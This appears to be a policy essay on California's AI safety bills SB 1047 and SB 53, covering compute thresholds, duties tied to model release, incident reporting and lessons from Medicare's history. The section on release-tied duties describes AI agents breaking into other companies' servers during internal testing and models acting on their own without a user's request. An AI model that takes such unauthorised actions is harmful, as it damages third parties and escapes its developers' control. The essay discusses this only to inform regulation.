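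The cost of 10^26 operations depends on the chips. An Nvidia H100, the standard chip when Newsom vetoed the bill, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. A newer chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour would do the same work for about $83 million.

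Falling prices therefore open a gap in SB 1047. A developer could use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, spend less than $100 million, and have no duties under the bill. The state agency could have changed the operations threshold each year, but not the dollar threshold. SB 53 dropped the dollar threshold, so it avoids this gap.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists eight examples of the most capable models of March 2025. The table gives rough estimates for four of them, with costs calculated at the H100 rate. The Grok 3 figure is based on an estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

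| Model | Training operations | Cost | Covered by SB 1047? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 | 3 × 10^24 | $5 million | No |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | $5 million | No |
| Meta's Llama 3.3 | 6 × 10^24 | $9 million | No |
| xAI's Grok 3 | 4–5 × 10^26 | $600 million | Yes |

Three models that Governor Newsom's own experts considered frontier models were far below both limits. He had objected that SB 1047 would miss smaller models, and this objection proved correct sooner than most people expected.

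The limits would still cover the largest models of late 2026. A company with 100,000 H100s can do 10^26 operations in about a month, and the leading American developers have far more computing power. The flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are very probably over both limits, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "critical" for its cybersecurity abilities. The models most likely to fall outside them are small ones trained on the outputs of larger ones, and cheaper models from companies outside the leading group.

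Caputo sees a deeper problem with limits on training compute. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models partly by letting them reason for longer when they answer a question, and a limit on training doesn't count the computing power this uses. SB 53 does count the computing power used in later rounds of training, but a customer can still get more out of a model below the limit by running it for longer or running many copies together. Caputo also notes that the European Union's AI Act regulates "models", a word that fits poorly now that much of the risk comes from agents and larger systems built around models.

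A computing threshold is still an easy way to find the companies that matter most, but a drafter who expects a long wait should treat the number as a placeholder and let an agency change it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators allow for replacing the measure itself, as well as updating its value. President Biden's 2023 order did this by setting a provisional threshold of 10^26 that the Commerce Secretary could replace. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and state law has since made the number permanent.

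### Duties that begin at release

Some duties in a draft become outdated because companies change how they use their models. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and releases it in June. Between those dates, its engineers use the model as an agent that writes code, runs experiments and can reach the internet. If the agent breaks into another company's servers in March, a ban on releasing dangerous models would not apply because the model has not been released, and a transparency report due in June would come three months after the break-in.

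Drafters who tied duties to release were thinking of a chatbot, which does little harm until the public can use it. An agent can do harm before release if it has a network connection, and in 2026 companies disclosed several intrusions that happened during tests. A government test before release also comes too late to prevent such harm, and it may lengthen the dangerous period if the developer keeps using the model internally while waiting for approval.

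SB 1047 handled the risks from internal use better than some later bills. It required developers to assess a model before using it for most purposes, as well as before releasing it. The first item on its list of reportable incidents was a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, which could happen at any stage. SB 53's summaries of the risks from internal use help officials notice a pattern, but they come every three months, which is too slow to stop an agent.

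Incident reporting rules remain useful over time because an event triggers the duty to report, regardless of which technology caused it or who was using it. A narrow definition can still limit them, as in SB 53, where the requirement of death or injury excludes most thefts and losses of control. Whistleblower protection depends even less on technology, since it concerns employees and the people who might fire them. It will become less effective if companies hand more of their safety testing to models, because fewer people will be in a position to report a problem.

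Letting an agency write the details is the most flexible approach, but the result depends on who runs the agency. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A bill written before then may have relied on vague wording to give officials discretion, so its next sponsor should state plainly what officials may change. Vague wording can also be expensive, as it was when Medicare agreed to pay "reasonable" charges.

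### What employer insurance replaced

While Truman's plan waited, most of the people it would have covered got insurance from their employers. This began before Congress had finished rejecting the plan. Thomasson's *Health Insurance in the United States* traces it to the Second World War, when the government limited wage increases but let employers compete for workers by offering insurance. In 1949 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that unions could bargain over benefits as well as pay.

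Tax law made employer-paid health insurance hard to leave. Under a 1943 ruling, which Congress extended in 1954, employees generally paid no income tax on what their employer spent on their insurance. A worker taxed at 20 percent kept $80 of a $100 raise but got the full value of $100 of insurance.

In 1951 commercial insurers covered 41.5 million people for hospital costs, and Blue Cross and Blue Shield covered 40.9 million. Some people had both, so the total was below 82 million, but it was probably around half the population. By 1968, 79 percent of people under 65 had private insurance. Insurers had largely left out older people, who remained the group for the government to insure.

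The AMA had promoted private insurance to head off Truman's plan, and many people accepted it as "the lesser evil", according to *Major Issues in National Health Insurance*. Medicare's drafters later made a similar calculation when they added Medicaid, which helped millions of people but was also designed as an argument against a bigger programme. Mills expected opponents to call Medicare an "entering wedge" for compulsory insurance for everyone, and he asked Cohen how to reply. Cohen suggested covering the poor as well.

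### Whether weak AI laws will block strong ones

A weak AI law could displace a strong one if it leads voters to believe the problem is under control. Companies that have hired staff and written procedures to comply with SB 53 would also have an interest in keeping it, and can argue that a new system would waste that work. The industry's growth matters more, because every hospital or bank that builds its software on a frontier model would suffer if the government switched the model off. Using a shutdown power would have inconvenienced some chatbot users in 2023 but might interrupt medical care by 2030, so Congress would be more reluctant to create one.

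The opposite view is that a weak law gives later legislators something to build on, as Kerr-Mills did. Kerr-Mills's poor results strengthened the case for Medicare, but many experts had seen it from the start as a necessary companion to insurance. In the spring of 1962, some opponents on Ways and Means were reportedly willing to back a limited form of Medicare, which might have given it a 13–12 majority. One of their conditions was ending Kerr-Mills. The administration refused, so the programme still existed and could be expanded into Medicaid three years later.

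Employer insurance and Kerr-Mills had opposite effects because employer insurance worked well for most of the people who had it, while Kerr-Mills plainly did not help most of the people it was for. According to the Social Security Administration's history, opponents of social insurance had their best chance to pass an adequate alternative during the Eisenhower years, and their failure to do so contributed a good deal to Medicare's eventual success.

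By that standard, SB 53 is more likely to be a base for stricter law than an obstacle to it. It gives ordinary people no benefit they would fight to keep, and New York and Illinois have already added to it. Federal preemption is the greater danger because it would stop states from adding more, however weak the federal rules were. The effect of the industry's growth is harder to judge. Growth makes a strict rule more costly, but it also increases the number of people whom a failure could hurt and who might therefore demand such a rule.

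### What twenty years cost

The delay hurt old people mostly financially. In 1950 about 10.5 million of the 12 million Americans over 65 had no health insurance. By the early 1960s perhaps half had some hospital coverage, but the older population had grown so much that eight or nine million people still had none. A long hospital stay could use up a retired couple's savings or leave them dependent on their children.

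It is harder to show that the delay caused many deaths. The economists Amy Finkelstein and Robin McKnight found in 2008 that Medicare had no detectable effect on old people's death rates in its first ten years. Their explanation was that people with dangerous but treatable illnesses had usually gone to hospital even without insurance. But Medicare cut out-of-pocket spending by about 40 percent for the quarter of old people who paid the most for care. Neither finding measures what Truman's plan might have done for younger people without employer insurance.

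Each year without Medicare hurt people, but when the law finally came, it was worth about as much to the next generation of old people. That makes it a comforting precedent for patient reformers, though a law against AI catastrophes might be worth less if it came late.

Suppose that, without a law, the chance of an irreversible disaster is the same each year, *p*. The probability that a law passed after *T* years comes before any such disaster is then (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table applies this formula to the number of years some earlier bills waited, using invented values of *p*.

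| Wait | If the risk is 2% a year | If the risk is 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year, as from SB 1047 to SB 53 | 98% | 80% |
| 5 years, as for the food and drug bill | 90% | 33% |
| 13 years, as for Medicare's hospital plan | 77% | 5% |
| 20 years, as from Truman's message to Medicare | 67% | 1% |

People who expect rapid progress believe something like the right-hand column, so they think a bill that becomes law in 2039 would come too late to matter. Wiener told MIT Technology Review that legislators were running short of time. According to Newsroom America, he was reacting to a report from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which many readers took as evidence that Anthropic's models were now meaningfully helping to improve themselves. He had hoped Congress would act before the end of 2026, and warned that society could "sleepwalk into a disaster".

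Sceptics think the yearly risk is much lower, and some doubt that the danger is a single event. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will take decades to spread because organisations change slowly. Their argument is mainly about how soon people will trust models with important work, so the rapid improvement in models since then doesn't refute it by itself. If AI causes many separate accidents over decades, as drugs and cars have, a late law will still prevent most of them. Legislators who wait will also know more. SB 1047's thresholds looked sensible in 2024, but within six months they failed to cover some models that experts placed at the frontier.

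The sceptics make a stronger case against panic than for patience. If they are right about the risk, a law passed too early wastes some money and has to be amended, which is a familiar nuisance, but if they are wrong and Congress waits, there may be no later Congress able to correct the mistake. Even if the risk is 20 percent a year, though, a law that passes within two years has a 64 percent chance of arriving in time. Someone who holds this gloomier view therefore has good reason to keep drafting, but little reason to work on a bill that would not pass until the late 2030s.
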